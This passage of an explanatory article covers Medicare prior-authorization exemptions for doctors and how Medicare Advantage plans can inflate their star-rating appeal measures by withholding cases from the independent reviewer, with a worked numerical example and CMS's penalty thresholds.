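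CMS and the companies are introducing exemptions from review that could reduce delays without hurrying anyone. Doctors qualify if they have submitted at least ten requests and had at least 90 percent approved. Companies can check exempt doctors later by asking for up to ten records a year. A company loses little by exempting a doctor whose requests are nearly all valid, because it would have paid to review them and earned nothing for approving them.

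The delays would do more harm if CMS extended the programme to urgent care. A June 2025 planning document that EFF released lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions. In a June 2026 statement, Sutton said CMS wasn't considering changes to the list of services.

### Appeals that never reached the outside reviewer

Medicare rates each Medicare Advantage plan from one to five stars and pays bonuses to plans with high ratings. The ratings have included both the share of appeals that a plan decided on time and the share of its decisions that a reviewer independent of the plan upheld. The quality of a plan's decisions can therefore affect its bonus.

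If a plan rejects an appeal or misses the deadline, it must forward the case to the reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask. CMS calculates both measures from the cases the reviewer receives, so a plan can improve its scores on both by failing to forward its worst cases.

Suppose a plan has 100 cases to forward. It handled 15 of them late, and the reviewer would overturn 12 of the 100, including four of the late ones.

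| | Forwards all 100 | Leaves out the 15 late cases |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on time | 85% | 100% |
| Upheld by the reviewer | 88% | 90.6% |

A plan could get the better figures through disorganised record-keeping as well as through deliberate gaming.

In 2018, CMS adopted a graduated penalty for plans that fail to forward required cases. CMS uses separate data on plans' appeals to estimate the share each plan left out. A plan can lose one star on the appeal measures if that share is at least 20 percent, and up to four stars if it is at least 80 percent. The plan in the example left out 15 percent, so it would keep its improved figures. The 20 percent threshold protects plans from losing a star over a few clerical mistakes, but it lets a plan omit some of its worst cases without penalty.

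Even if a plan forwarded every required case, the measures would miss bad first decisions that it corrects on appeal. Suppose a plan wrongly refuses 100 requests, 18 patients appeal, and the plan promptly grants all 18. It has nothing to forward, so neither measure gets worse, although 82 patients never got care that the plan should have covered. In June 2024, the inspector general found a similar pattern in skilled nursing care, where insurers reversed nearly every refusal that patients appealed. To count patients like the other 82, CMS would have to send the outside reviewer a random sample of unappealed refusals.
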